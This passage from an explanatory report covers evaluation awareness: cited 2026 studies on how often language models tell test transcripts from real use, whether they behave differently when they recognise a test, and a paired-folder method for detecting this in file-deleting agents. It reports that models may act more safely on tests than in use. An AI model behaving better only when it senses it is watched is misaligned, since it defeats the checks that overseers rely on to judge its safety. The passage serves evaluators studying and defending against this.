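The argument correctly shows that testing a model is not enough, but it does not show that such tests are uninformative. GPT-4o's score in any one of these four set-ups would have matched its score in the others. But nobody could have known this from testing GPT-4o in one set-up or from the results for Claude. The argument also applies to tests of whole systems, since a result from one clinic may not hold in another with different patients and staff.

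### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, even if the tasks are the same. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

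Some of models' ability to recognise tests depends on obvious clues. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controlled for prompt format, the best open model's score fell to 62 per cent, and several others scored at about chance. Realistic tests also give fewer clues. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated deployments.

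The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests, and other work in which models' explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But according to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), what models learn about tests in training may make them act more safely on tests without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

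The office's evaluator can look for this effect by running the same risky errands twice, once in a folder labelled "agent test" and once on a faithful copy of a working drive. If the agent deletes more files in the copy, the evaluator should distrust the results from the labelled folder. If it deletes the same number in both, it may be ignoring the label, or it may have recognised both as tests.
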